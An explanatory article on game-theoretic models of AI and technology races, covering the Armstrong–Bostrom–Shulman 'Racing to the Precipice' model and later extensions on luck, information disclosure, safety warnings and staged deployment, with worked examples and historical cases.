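# Later AI race models: uncertainty, spillovers and regulation

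## What did the original race model assume and conclude?

An AI race model uses game theory to study competitors who each want to be first to build a powerful artificial intelligence and who can go faster by taking less care. It calculates how much care a self-interested competitor would take, given a few quantities such as how able the competitors are and how much each would mind losing. Economists have modelled races for inventions since the late 1970s. The AI models centre on a disaster risk that the research itself creates and that all competitors share. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the older models lack such a risk.

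This line of work starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a short technical report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. A journal version with the same title appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. The report is still the usual starting point for later work. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit it with first formalizing the race to the bottom on AI safety, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites it for showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Armstrong and colleagues had AI in mind, but nothing in the algebra is specific to AI, and they offer the model for any technology race in which reaching the goal first brings a large advantage.

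### Nash equilibrium

The solution of such a model is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A standard example, also used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, is the Prisoners' Dilemma. Two players each have a cooperative and a selfish option. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both are selfish, each gets 1; if only one is selfish, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. When both cooperate, either player could get 3 instead of 2 by turning selfish, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Mutual selfishness is one, because a player who turned cooperative alone would drop from 1 to 0. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for every player than some other outcome.

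A game may also have more than one equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a deer only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both hunting deer is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Which one occurs depends on what each hunter expects the other to do.

In the original model the teams choose from a continuous scale of safety, but the logic is the same. Armstrong and colleagues imagine each team cutting its safety slightly and the others responding with small cuts of their own, until they reach an equilibrium where no team gains from a further cut.

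### The set-up

Each of n teams has a capability c, which is how quickly it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Capabilities are random and independent, with every value between 0 and an upper limit µ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI.

The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level. With probability 1 − s, there is a disaster that harms every team.

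A team's payoff is 1 if it wins with a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity towards its rivals, which is the same for all teams towards all others. If e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), who build on the same equations in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret e = 0.4 to mean that a team regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

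The capability range µ determines how much the race depends on skill rather than recklessness. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by exactly one point. If µ is 10, that point is a tenth of the distance between the weakest and the strongest possible team, so skipping precautions seldom changes who wins. If µ is 0.5, the point is twice that distance, so a weak team that drops all precautions will beat a strong team that keeps them.

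### No information

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. In the no-information case, a team knows neither its rivals' capabilities nor its own. Armstrong and colleagues defend the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability by comparing it with AI research in 2013. Organizations then knew their staff and budgets, but they didn't know how hard AI was or which route led to it, so they couldn't tell how much progress those resources would bring.

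Since no team knows anything that distinguishes it from the others, all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its score rises by ε. This changes the result only if the team was about to lose to its best rival by less than ε. The team's own capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length µ, so the chance that it falls in that sliver of width ε is ε/µ, however many rivals there are.
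2. Winning is worth s to the team, since its AI succeeds with probability s. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × es/µ.
3. The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that event its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal: es/µ = 1/n. Hence s = µ/(en).

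Safety cannot exceed 1, so when µ is at least en, the teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero. Otherwise the risk is 1 − µ/(en).

The derivation also shows why extra competitors make the race more dangerous. A team with many rivals loses less by cutting safety, because its own caution protects it only if it wins, and it will probably lose whatever it does. The gain from cutting safety does not depend on n, the number of teams.

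### Private information

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability but only the range from which the others' capabilities were randomly drawn. The solution is now a rule that sets a team's safety level according to its capability x, s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. Game theorists call this a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, because players act on probabilities about what they cannot see. With two teams and e = 1, the rule becomes s = x/2, so a team of capability 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team of capability 2 or more takes full precautions.

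Less capable teams take more risks, for the same reason that extra rivals made the race more dangerous. A team near the bottom of the capability range rarely wins, so it rarely bears the consequences of its low safety, whereas a strong team takes more care because it expects to win. Weak teams still don't overtake stronger ones by neglecting safety. In equilibrium, scores rise with capability, so the most capable team always wins, and the danger arises when even that team has low capability.

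Armstrong and colleagues average the disaster risk over all possible values of the randomly assigned capabilities. They obtain 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) when µ is above that value.

### Public information

In the public-information case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap ∆ between it and the runner-up (the laggard). To overtake a leader with safety level s, the laggard must go below s − ∆. Winning this way is worth just under s − ∆ to the laggard, while conceding is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when es = ∆, so the leader can keep its lead with a safety level of at most ∆/e. If the gap is at least as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety and still keep its lead.

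With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster. It would prefer to be more careful, but then the laggard, which has less to lose, would win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the laggard's equilibrium safety level, which is 1 − e times the leader's. At full enmity (e = 1), the laggard therefore takes no precautions. It still loses, but its willingness to go that far keeps the leader's safety level down.

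The average risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when the capability range µ is below the enmity e. When µ is larger than e, the term (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) is added. For a wide capability range, the risk is close to ne/(2µ), so it rises in proportion to the number of teams n and to enmity, and falls as the range widens.

### A worked example

If two teams have full enmity (e = 1), a capability range of 2 and no information, then s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both teams are completely safe and the risk is zero.

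With private information, each team knows only its own capability and sets its safety at half that level. If two teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2, the higher one averages 4/3. The winner's safety therefore averages 2/3, and the risk is 33%.

With public information, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. In a quarter of races, the lead is at least 1, so the leader is fully safe. In the other three quarters, its safety averages 44%. The overall disaster risk is therefore 42%.

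The teams' abilities and dislike of losing stay the same, so the change in what they know is enough to raise the risk from zero to more than two in five. The zero is somewhat fragile, because µ = 2 is exactly the point at which uninformed teams reach full safety. With a range of 1, the three risks would be 50%, 67% and 67%. The same formulas give the following risks for other settings.

| Teams | Enmity e | Range µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
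|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

### The four conclusions

The more a race depends on capability rather than on cutting corners, the safer it is. This holds in every information case, and as µ, the weight of capability, approaches zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much to change µ, since it is largely a property of the technology. Their one suggestion is to steer research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little return.

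**Enmity.** Less enmity always means less risk. In the table, halving it with two teams and a range of 2 lowers the public-information risk from 42% to 23%. The authors see more room for action here, and they list building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Better relations might also allow the teams to agree to leave the Nash equilibrium when it is particularly dangerous.

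Adding teams usually increases the danger. Without information, and with public information, an added team raises the risk, or leaves it at zero if µ is so large that uninformed teams are fully safe. With private information, more teams can lower the risk. With e = 1 and µ = 10, for example, it is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only teams of low capability take risks in that case, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that the best one is weak. At µ = 2, however, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 33% to 67%.

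At full enmity, the risk curves for two and five teams cross at a range of about 7.3, where the risk has already fallen to 2.5%, so extra competitors reduce the risk only when it is already low. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. They think splitting groups would be useful only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams somehow forgot each other's capabilities.

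The abstract states without qualification that the danger grows as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own, a conclusion the authors call surprising. The body of the paper supports a weaker claim. Risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but whether public or private information is more dangerous depends on the other quantities. At full enmity, the two carry the same risk up to µ = 1, and public information is more dangerous above that. At low enmity and a small capability range, public information can be safer, as in the fourth row of the table, where the risk is 67%, compared with 78% under private information.

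The difference at large µ arises because, with private information, a reckless winner requires every team to be weak at once, and the probability of that shrinks like 1/µⁿ. A runner-up close to the leader is enough when information is public, and the probability of that shrinks only like 1/µ.

Armstrong and colleagues count their result as a special case of what Bostrom calls an information hazard, which is true information that does harm by spreading. Based on the qualified version of the result, they advise encouraging teams to share what they know where capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping it secret where either is high. They concede that anyone's ability to control what the teams know is limited. Secrecy also makes it harder to build trust, which they hope will lower enmity, so two of the four conclusions can support opposite policies in the same race.

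In the abstract of the journal version, Armstrong and colleagues say the practical lessons depend on whether the results persist in more realistic models and analysis.

### The assumptions that later work changes

Later authors have mostly kept the trade-off between speed and safety and changed the assumptions around it. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, drop the rule that the best score always wins. They call it a strong assumption, since it amounts to perfect knowledge of how research turns into results, and replace it with a contest function, a formula that gives the weaker performer some chance of winning. The certainty matters in the original model because even a tiny advantage in score settles the race, so a team close behind the leader has a strong incentive to give up some safety for a slightly higher score.

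The original model also simplifies timing. All teams choose their safety levels once, at the same moment, and then the race is over. Fudenberg and Koh therefore class it among static games with once-and-for-all decisions. Even under public information, a team knows only its rivals' capabilities. It cannot see them cut corners or slow down, and so cannot respond by doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues mention a dynamic process as one possible refinement, along with enmities that differ between teams and imprecise information about capabilities.

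The original model also assumes that only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues justify this by counting a team as the winner if its careless AI causes a disaster before anyone else has finished. This definition fits a single decisive invention better than a long programme of hazardous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which the loser's precautions also matter, up to as much as the winner's. In the original model, everyone loses everything in a disaster, whereas in *To regulate or not* (2019) only the unsafe developer bears the risk.

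The teams may not know capabilities, but they all know µ and e, how much a victory is worth, how bad a disaster would be, and how likely a given level of safety is to prevent one. Roussel and colleagues also object that the original model does not let the cost of disaster exceed the value of winning, as their own model does. The original model can already represent this through enmity, because only the ratio between the payoffs affects what a team does. Enmity is the loss from being beaten divided by the loss from disaster, with both measured from a safe win. If W is the winner's advantage in their model, C is the cost of disaster, and a safe win is worth 1, then rescaling their payoffs gives the original ones with e = W/(1 + C). For example, a winner's advantage of 1 and a disaster cost of 4 correspond to an enmity of 0.2. A worse disaster therefore has the same effect in the original model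 as lower enmity, and makes the teams more careful. The original model cannot represent uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be.

Finally, the model has no regulator to inspect the teams, fine careless ones, reward careful ones or enforce promises, so it does not include the agreements that Armstrong and colleagues recommend. Bova and colleagues model one such agreement, a pledge by developers to give away much of any enormous profit, which works by lowering the effective enmity between them. Researchers use evolutionary game models, in which developers copy what has worked for others instead of calculating a best reply, to study when a regulator should intervene.

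## Does knowing a rival's capability make a race more dangerous?

The most surprising claim in the original model's abstract was that danger grows as competitors learn more about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues re-examine this claim by adding luck to the race. They consider states, rather than companies, racing to develop dangerous military technologies such as biological weapons or powerful AI. They conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is very likely to win. When luck matters more, they find that public knowledge is safer. Their reasoning shows well how disclosure can either increase or reduce danger, but one of the formulas behind the comparison contains an error, and the conclusion is weaker than their article suggests.

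### A race with luck

As in the original model, two states draw random capabilities and choose their safety levels, and capability minus safety gives a state's performance, k. But the higher k no longer always wins. State i beats state j with probability

exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)),

where exp is the exponential function. This is a logistic contest function, and only the difference between the two performances matters to it. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a coin toss, whatever the states do. A performance lead of 0.1 wins 60% of the time at m = 4, 73% at m = 10, 88% at m = 20 and more than 99% at m = 50. As m grows without bound, the smallest lead wins for certain, so the original model is the limiting case without luck.

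Decisiveness, m, sets how reliably better performance turns into victory, while the capability range, µ, sets how far apart the competitors are likely to be. Decisiveness also differs from ignorance about capabilities, because a state may know exactly how capable it is and still not know whether its approach will work.

In an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) apply the idea to AI. They suggest that decisiveness is high if developers can reach transformative AI by running known algorithms on more computing power, since the developer with more resources then has a fairly sure path. If researchers are still searching among many possible ideas, decisiveness is low because a weaker team may find the right one first.

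### How much care the states take

The case of public information is easiest to follow when two states know they are equally capable. Both choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its performance rises by ε. At even odds the contest function has a slope of m/4, so the state's chance of winning rises by εm/4.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth es, as in the original model, where e is enmity. The expected gain is therefore ε × mes/4.
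3. Half the time the state would have won anyway, and its technology is now less likely to succeed by ε. The expected cost is ε/2.
4. Gain and cost are equal when s = 2/(em), with the usual ceiling of 1.

At an enmity of 0.9, equal rivals choose a safety level of 56% when m = 4 and 11% when m = 20. In the limit where luck plays no part, they take no precautions.

For unequal rivals there is no simple formula, but the same trade-off can be solved numerically. With a capability gap of 1, an enmity of 0.9 as before, and m = 4, the leader is completely safe, while the laggard chooses 40% safety and wins about one race in six. The disaster risk is 10%, compared with 44% for equal rivals. At m = 20, the risk is about 4% with the gap and 89% without it.

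This example shows both effects that Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to disclosure. The race may ease if rivals discover that they are far apart, but if they discover that they are close, each may cut safety to get past the other. They describe the first effect partly as weak laggards giving up, whereas here it comes entirely from the leader. The laggard is less careful when it is far behind (40%) than when it is level (56%), and the risk falls because the careful leader usually wins.

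When states know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level,

s = µ / (2e[F(µ) − F(0)]).

F describes the distribution of capability after luck shifts it up or down, and F(µ) − F(0) is the probability that the shifted value still lies between 0 and µ. Without luck this probability is 1, and the formula reduces to the original one for two teams, µ/(2e). Luck lowers this probability and so raises safety. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the risk is 20% in the limit, 7% at m = 7, and zero once m is below about 4.8. The paper treats this case as a lower bound on what real states know, since a state that enters such a race usually has some idea of how to build the technology.

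With private information, a state knows its own capability x but only the range from which its rival's was drawn. Under the published rule, s(x) equals the integral of F(c)ᵉ over all c up to x, divided by F(x)ᵉ. More capable states take more care, as in the original model. Without luck, the rule becomes x/(e + 1), which is the original model's rule for two teams.

### The published comparison

Emery-Xu and colleagues draw three results from these formulas. The first is that risk usually rises with decisiveness, because a state has little reason to cut corners if doing so barely improves its chances. They prove this for no information and private information, except where risk is already zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher in the limit where luck plays no part than when luck decides everything. In their simulations, it climbs steeply up to about m = 20 and then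 falls slightly.

Second, having no information is never more dangerous than having private information. A state that doesn't know its own strength has an even chance of being behind, so it can't tell whether it needs to gamble, and it knows that its rival is equally uninformed. Emery and colleagues also find that no information is at least as safe as public information, though for this they rely on graphs for selected settings.

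The third result concerns the information hazard, which appeared in the original model's comparison of public and private information. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. A label in the August 2023 draft marks this setting as the point where the two are equally safe in the original model, and the 2013 formulas do give a risk of 49% in both cases. So the simulated hazard that appears above 6 fades again as luck disappears.

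The authors explain the crossing by where the risk comes from. When capabilities are public, it comes from closely matched states. Without luck, the smallest cut in safety decides a close race. With luck, the same cut only shifts the odds a little, so both states gain much less from it and become more careful. When capabilities are private, nobody knows whether the race is close, and the risk comes from states of low capability. These states tend to trail by some margin, so a little more luck hardly changes their odds, and the authors infer that they go on taking risks. Luck also lets reckless states win from behind more often, which by itself raises the risk in both cases. On this account, greater caution outweighs that effect sooner when capabilities are public.

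### An error in the private-information case

The formula for private information fails a simple check. If µ is almost zero, all states have practically the same capability, so there is nothing to learn about anyone and the three information cases should produce the same safety level. At full enmity, the conditions for no information and for public information both give 2/m, as long as that is below 1, but the formula for private information gives 1.39/m, almost a third less.

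The discrepancy arises because the derivation treats luck as part of the rival's capability, as if the rival knew its luck when it chose its safety level. In the game the article describes, both states choose their safety levels before luck is determined. Without luck, the two cases are the same and the formula is correct.

The table shows how much this matters for the simulated race (µ = 1.44, e = 0.9). The third and fifth columns give the risks corresponding to the winner's average safety, which the 2022 draft reports for private and public information at two values of m. The draft labels its safety figures with an enmity of 0.2, but they match its formulas at 0.9. The fourth column gives approximate risks from solving the private case directly, by balancing the gain and loss from a small safety cut over all the capabilities the rival might have.

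| Decisiveness m | No information | Private, published formula | Private, solved directly | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 37% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

With the published formula, public information is safer at m = 4 and slightly more dangerous at m = 7, as the authors report. With the direct solution, private information is safer at both. The formula's error is larger than the difference it was used to measure, so its results are no longer evidence for a crossing near m = 6. The verbal explanation is also much weaker, because states with private information respond to luck more strongly than the authors thought.

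This result comes from one setting, so it does not show that secrecy is always safer. Armstrong and colleagues had already found that making capabilities public can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little. The finding that luck makes races less dangerous still holds, as does the observation that disclosure can make an uneven race safer and an even one more dangerous. How often each happens depends on the spread of capabilities, which nobody has measured for a real race. A policy of publishing capabilities whenever progress is uncertain would need stronger evidence than this simulation provides.

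### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four episodes, sorted by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap to a capable leader was large. They expect a laggard to take high risks if the gap is large and capabilities are private, or if the gap is small and capabilities are public.

The paper's example of a large, private gap is the race for intercontinental ballistic missiles. In 1957 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper argues that credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race.

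The case fits the model only loosely. In the model, private information means that a state knows its own position and has a correct idea of the range its rival came from, whereas the United States had a wrong idea of that range. Its later conduct is also awkward for the argument, because it discovered in 1961 that it led by a wide margin and still went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Much of this was also a competition to accumulate weapons, which the authors distinguish from a race to invent one.

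The episode does show that an exaggerated view of a rival can drive a race. Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, argue more generally that mistaken fears about other countries' technologies have led the United States to rush into building military technologies it didn't necessarily need. This is an argument for accurate information, but the contest model doesn't account for this argument because it assumes states are never wrong about the odds.

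The paper's example of a small, public gap is the Space Race. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the delayed Vanguard project higher priority, and the first American satellite followed four months later. Publicity clearly sped up the laggard. It is harder to say whether it raised the danger of a disaster that harms everyone, and the paper acknowledges that the Space Race probably carried less risk overall than many other technology races.

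The paper uses South Africa's nuclear programme as an example of a small gap kept private. South Africa secretly assembled its first bomb in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without setting off a race. But the paper names the two superpowers as its adversaries, and both had possessed nuclear weapons for decades, so it is odd to call the gap small. Secrecy may well have kept other states from starting their own programmes, but in the model both states are already racing and neither can choose to stay out.

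In the model, the remaining combination, a large capability gap that everyone knows about, should be calm. As an example, the paper cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states such as Argentina and Brazil forgo nuclear weapons and get access to peaceful nuclear technology. But the treaty also offers rewards and threatens retaliation. The model includes neither, and either could explain the restraint. North Korea did pursue a bomb despite being far behind, which the paper attributes to high enmity.

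The paper's Manhattan Project example illustrates decisiveness rather than disclosure, and relies largely on Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say how much an extra year of effort would achieve, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how much longer the bomb would take. Spending rose to 0.4% of national income by 1944, and the project went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

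The sequence fits the idea that rising decisiveness makes states less careful. But the United States also entered the war in December 1941, and the paper elsewhere attributes the same risk-taking to fear of a German victory (enmity) and uncertainty about German progress (private information). One case can't show how much each of these three factors contributed. According to the paper, the project also kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent, which none of the three explains well.

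All these cases were chosen to illustrate the argument. Testing it would require classifying a larger set of races by decisiveness and information before looking at how safely the states behaved. Even the classification of a single race is open to dispute. In the August 2023 draft, the Soviet leaders in the missile race know they are ahead and so proceed slowly. In the published version, they are bluffing, hoping the United States will give up. Both readings fit the model, but they imply opposite things about who was ahead.

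### Democracies and autocracies

In one extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how bad a disaster would be for them. They assume that democracies mind a disaster more, by analogy with research suggesting that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. In all three information cases, expected safety rises or stays the same as a disaster becomes worse for the states on average. A democracy also chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to its rival's corner-cutting by cutting corners too. Autocracies therefore make the race more dangerous through their rivals' choices as well as their own. These results depend on the assumption that democracies care more, for which Emery-Xu and colleagues offer no evidence from technology races.

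### When disclosure is a choice

The paper acknowledges several limits of its model. The model has two states with fixed budgets, and neither can decline to compete, although most countries have never tried to build a nuclear weapon. Decisiveness is constant and known to both states, whereas in the paper's account of the atomic bomb it rose as research advanced. Each added point of safety reduces performance by the same amount, and the states know exactly what their precautions achieve.

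Both states also choose once, at the same moment, so the game's ranking of information cases leaves out one benefit of openness. Over a longer race, rivals can make their own restraint depend on what they see the other side do. In the dynamic model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for instance, a longer delay before internal capabilities become visible makes pacing (slowing development so that safety can keep up) harder to sustain.

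Finally, the model treats what each competitor knows as given. Real competitors decide what to reveal, and may reveal more than they intend. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders act, for example by patching vulnerable software. It does not directly disclose the laboratory's progress, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may infer that it is falling behind and speed up.

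Ding's motivating example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Competitors also learned from the warning that Anthropic had a model able to find such vulnerabilities. Ding notes that public records are not enough to establish whether OpenAI changed its release schedule in response, so the example doesn't confirm the theory.

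In the model, the rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is sufficiently likely to be advanced. An advanced laboratory loses more when the rival speeds up, so it stays silent more often. The rival knows this and treats a warning as weaker evidence that the laboratory is advanced. If the rival sped up after every warning, so few advanced laboratories would issue warnings that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the rival therefore often speeds up after only some warnings.

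Suppose that 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and that the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the laboratory issuing the warning is advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. Issuing the warning brings a laboratory a benefit of 1.4, but it also loses a random amount between 0 and 5. Ding's formulas then imply that 8% of the advanced laboratories and 18% of the others issue warnings, and that the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. Exactly 40% of the laboratories that warn are advanced, so the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not.

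If a subsidy raises the benefit from 1.4 to 2.1, the shares that warn rise to 12% and 27%, and the rival speeds up after three-quarters of the warnings. Advanced laboratories still make up 40% of those that warn. A regulator who looked only at the published warnings would see more of them, just as accurate and from the same mix of laboratories, and could miss that each had become more likely to accelerate the race. The constant 40% depends on all rivals having the same threshold. If rivals differ in what speeding up costs them, the proportion rises somewhat with the subsidy.

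These results assume that the rival can still catch up. Ding notes that if the laboratory's lead were insurmountable, news of its progress would discourage investment instead. The contest model also distinguishes between close and distant rivals, but here the leader has a reason to keep quiet when the rival is close.

Even then, warning can be safer than silence. If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to reduce an accident risk it shares with everyone else, voluntary warnings lower the expected risk despite the extra racing. The laboratory bears part of the accident risk itself and is also worse off for issuing the warning and being chased, so it warns only when the protection outweighs the added danger. A subsidy can pay for warnings that add more danger, by speeding up the rival, than they prevent. Ding finds that the subsidy that minimizes accident risk is above zero only when the laboratory's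 own stake in avoiding an accident is small enough, and that even then it should be limited.

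## When does a country that is behind deploy a technology before it is safe?

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states learn about a dangerous technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy what they have or wait. In the models described so far, competitors choose how careful to be only once and cannot wait until they understand the technology better. The state that is behind deploys early if losing would be nearly as bad as a disaster and its cruder technology has some chance of working. It waits if it doesn't much mind losing, or if its technology has little chance of winning. Whether a wide gap is safer than a close race therefore depends on how hostile the two states are.

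### Deploying or waiting

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which replaces capability in the original model. A state can deploy any version of the technology up to its level. At level 2, for example, it can choose a level-2 version or a weaker level-1 version that it understands better. "Version" covers how a state uses a weapon as well as how it builds one. One of the paper's examples is President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons without asking him. This made it easier to stop a Soviet invasion quickly, but Eisenhower knew it also raised the risk of accidental nuclear war.

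Each period has four steps.

1. Both states see both knowledge levels. Each then chooses, at the same moment, whether to deploy and which version.
2. The state with the more powerful version makes the first attempt. If the versions are equal, chance decides who goes first. The attempt wins the race, causes a disaster that harms both states, or fails harmlessly.
3. After a harmless failure, the other state makes its attempt, if it has chosen to deploy.
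4. If the race is still open, each state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α.

Deploying the most powerful version a state can build (full deployment) causes a disaster with probability δ₀. Deploying the version one level below that (partial deployment) causes one with a smaller probability, δ₁. The chance of a harmless failure depends only on the version deployed, and is σ₁ for level 1 and a lower σ₂ for level 2. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology, and wins without risk if it gets to make an attempt.

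The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. These are the original model's payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so e is still enmity, here strictly between 0 and 1. Each state's payoff from a race that never ends is higher than its payoff from losing.

Waiting lets a state deploy the same version more safely later, or reach level 3 and win with no risk. But the rival may win first or cause a disaster in the meantime. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about waiting, because in its model a catastrophe that strikes everyone does not affect the decision about when to deploy.

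### The laggard's gamble

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In one chart, Stafford and colleagues set the risk of disaster at 11% for full deployment and 1% for partial deployment. They assume that a level-2 version fails harmlessly 75% of the time and that the chance of moving up a level is 1% per period. Suppose also that a level-1 version fails harmlessly 86% of the time, which their assumptions allow. If the laggard deploys that version, it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. The leader can deploy the same level-1 version with a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster.

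It may seem that no sensible state would accept odds of nearly four disasters to one victory. But the laggard compares them with what it expects if it does nothing. Call its expected loss in that case L. A win saves it L, and a disaster costs it a further 1 − L. Deploying is worthwhile if

(1 − σ₁ − δ₀) × L > δ₀ × (1 − L), which simplifies to (1 − σ₁) × L > δ₀.

With these numbers, L must be above 0.11/0.14, or about 0.79. The table shows the model's solutions for a laggard facing a leader that deploys partially.

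| Laggard's plan | Disaster | Laggard wins | Leader wins | Expected loss at e = 0.5 | Expected loss at e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back unless it catches up | 6.7% | 2.5% | 90.7% | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Deploy in every period | 40.7% | 11.4% | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The laggard deploys before the technology is safe if enmity is above about 0.79. At an enmity of 0.5, it holds back even though it will almost certainly lose, because losing is only half as bad as a disaster and deploying would make a disaster six times as likely. At 0.95, a disaster is hardly worse than the defeat it expects anyway, so it deploys, accepting a large increase in the risk of disaster for a better chance of winning.

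The laggard's decision also depends on how well its technology works. If a level-1 version failed harmlessly 88% of the time instead of 86%, the laggard would win only 1% of its attempts, and enmity would have to reach 0.94 before the laggard deployed. Stafford and colleagues find that enmity and the quality of the cruder technology can make up for each other only within limits, because a laggard holds back if either is low enough. People may react similarly to falling behind. In an exploratory analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

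The leader has less reason to gamble, but it doesn't wait either. At an enmity of 0.5, waiting for level 3 would avoid the 1% risk of each attempt, but the laggard would catch up first about half the time. The leader deploys partially because its expected loss is then 0.08, compared with 0.15 if it waits. It makes the same choice at an enmity of 0.95, where it also risks a disaster caused by the laggard. Deploying the level-2 version instead would guarantee the leader the first attempt, but its own disaster risk per attempt would rise from 1% to 11%. Its chance of winning would rise only from 13% to 14%.

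### When a wide gap is dangerous

If the laggard catches up, both states are at level 2, and in this example both deploy partially. The laggard uses a version as powerful as before, but with a 1% risk per attempt instead of 11%. The chance that the race ends in disaster is 6.8%, whether enmity is 0.5 or 0.95. If the laggard stays behind, the chance is 6.7% when enmity is 0.5 and 41% when it is 0.95.

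Stafford and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more generally if partial deployment is safe enough, full deployment is moderately risky, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. The relevant quantity is e × (1 − σ₁), enmity multiplied by the chance that a level-1 attempt settles the race one way or the other.

- If the product is at most 2δ₁, neither state deploys before someone reaches level 3, and there is no risk. The reasoning is the same as for the laggard's gamble: tied states that both wait each expect to lose e/2, so an attempt pays only if (1 − σ₁) × e/2 is greater than δ₁.
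- If the product is above 2δ₁ but below a second threshold, the laggard holds back until it catches up, and a tie is riskier than a gap.
- Above the second threshold, which is about 0.11 in the example, the laggard deploys while it is behind, and the gap is riskier.

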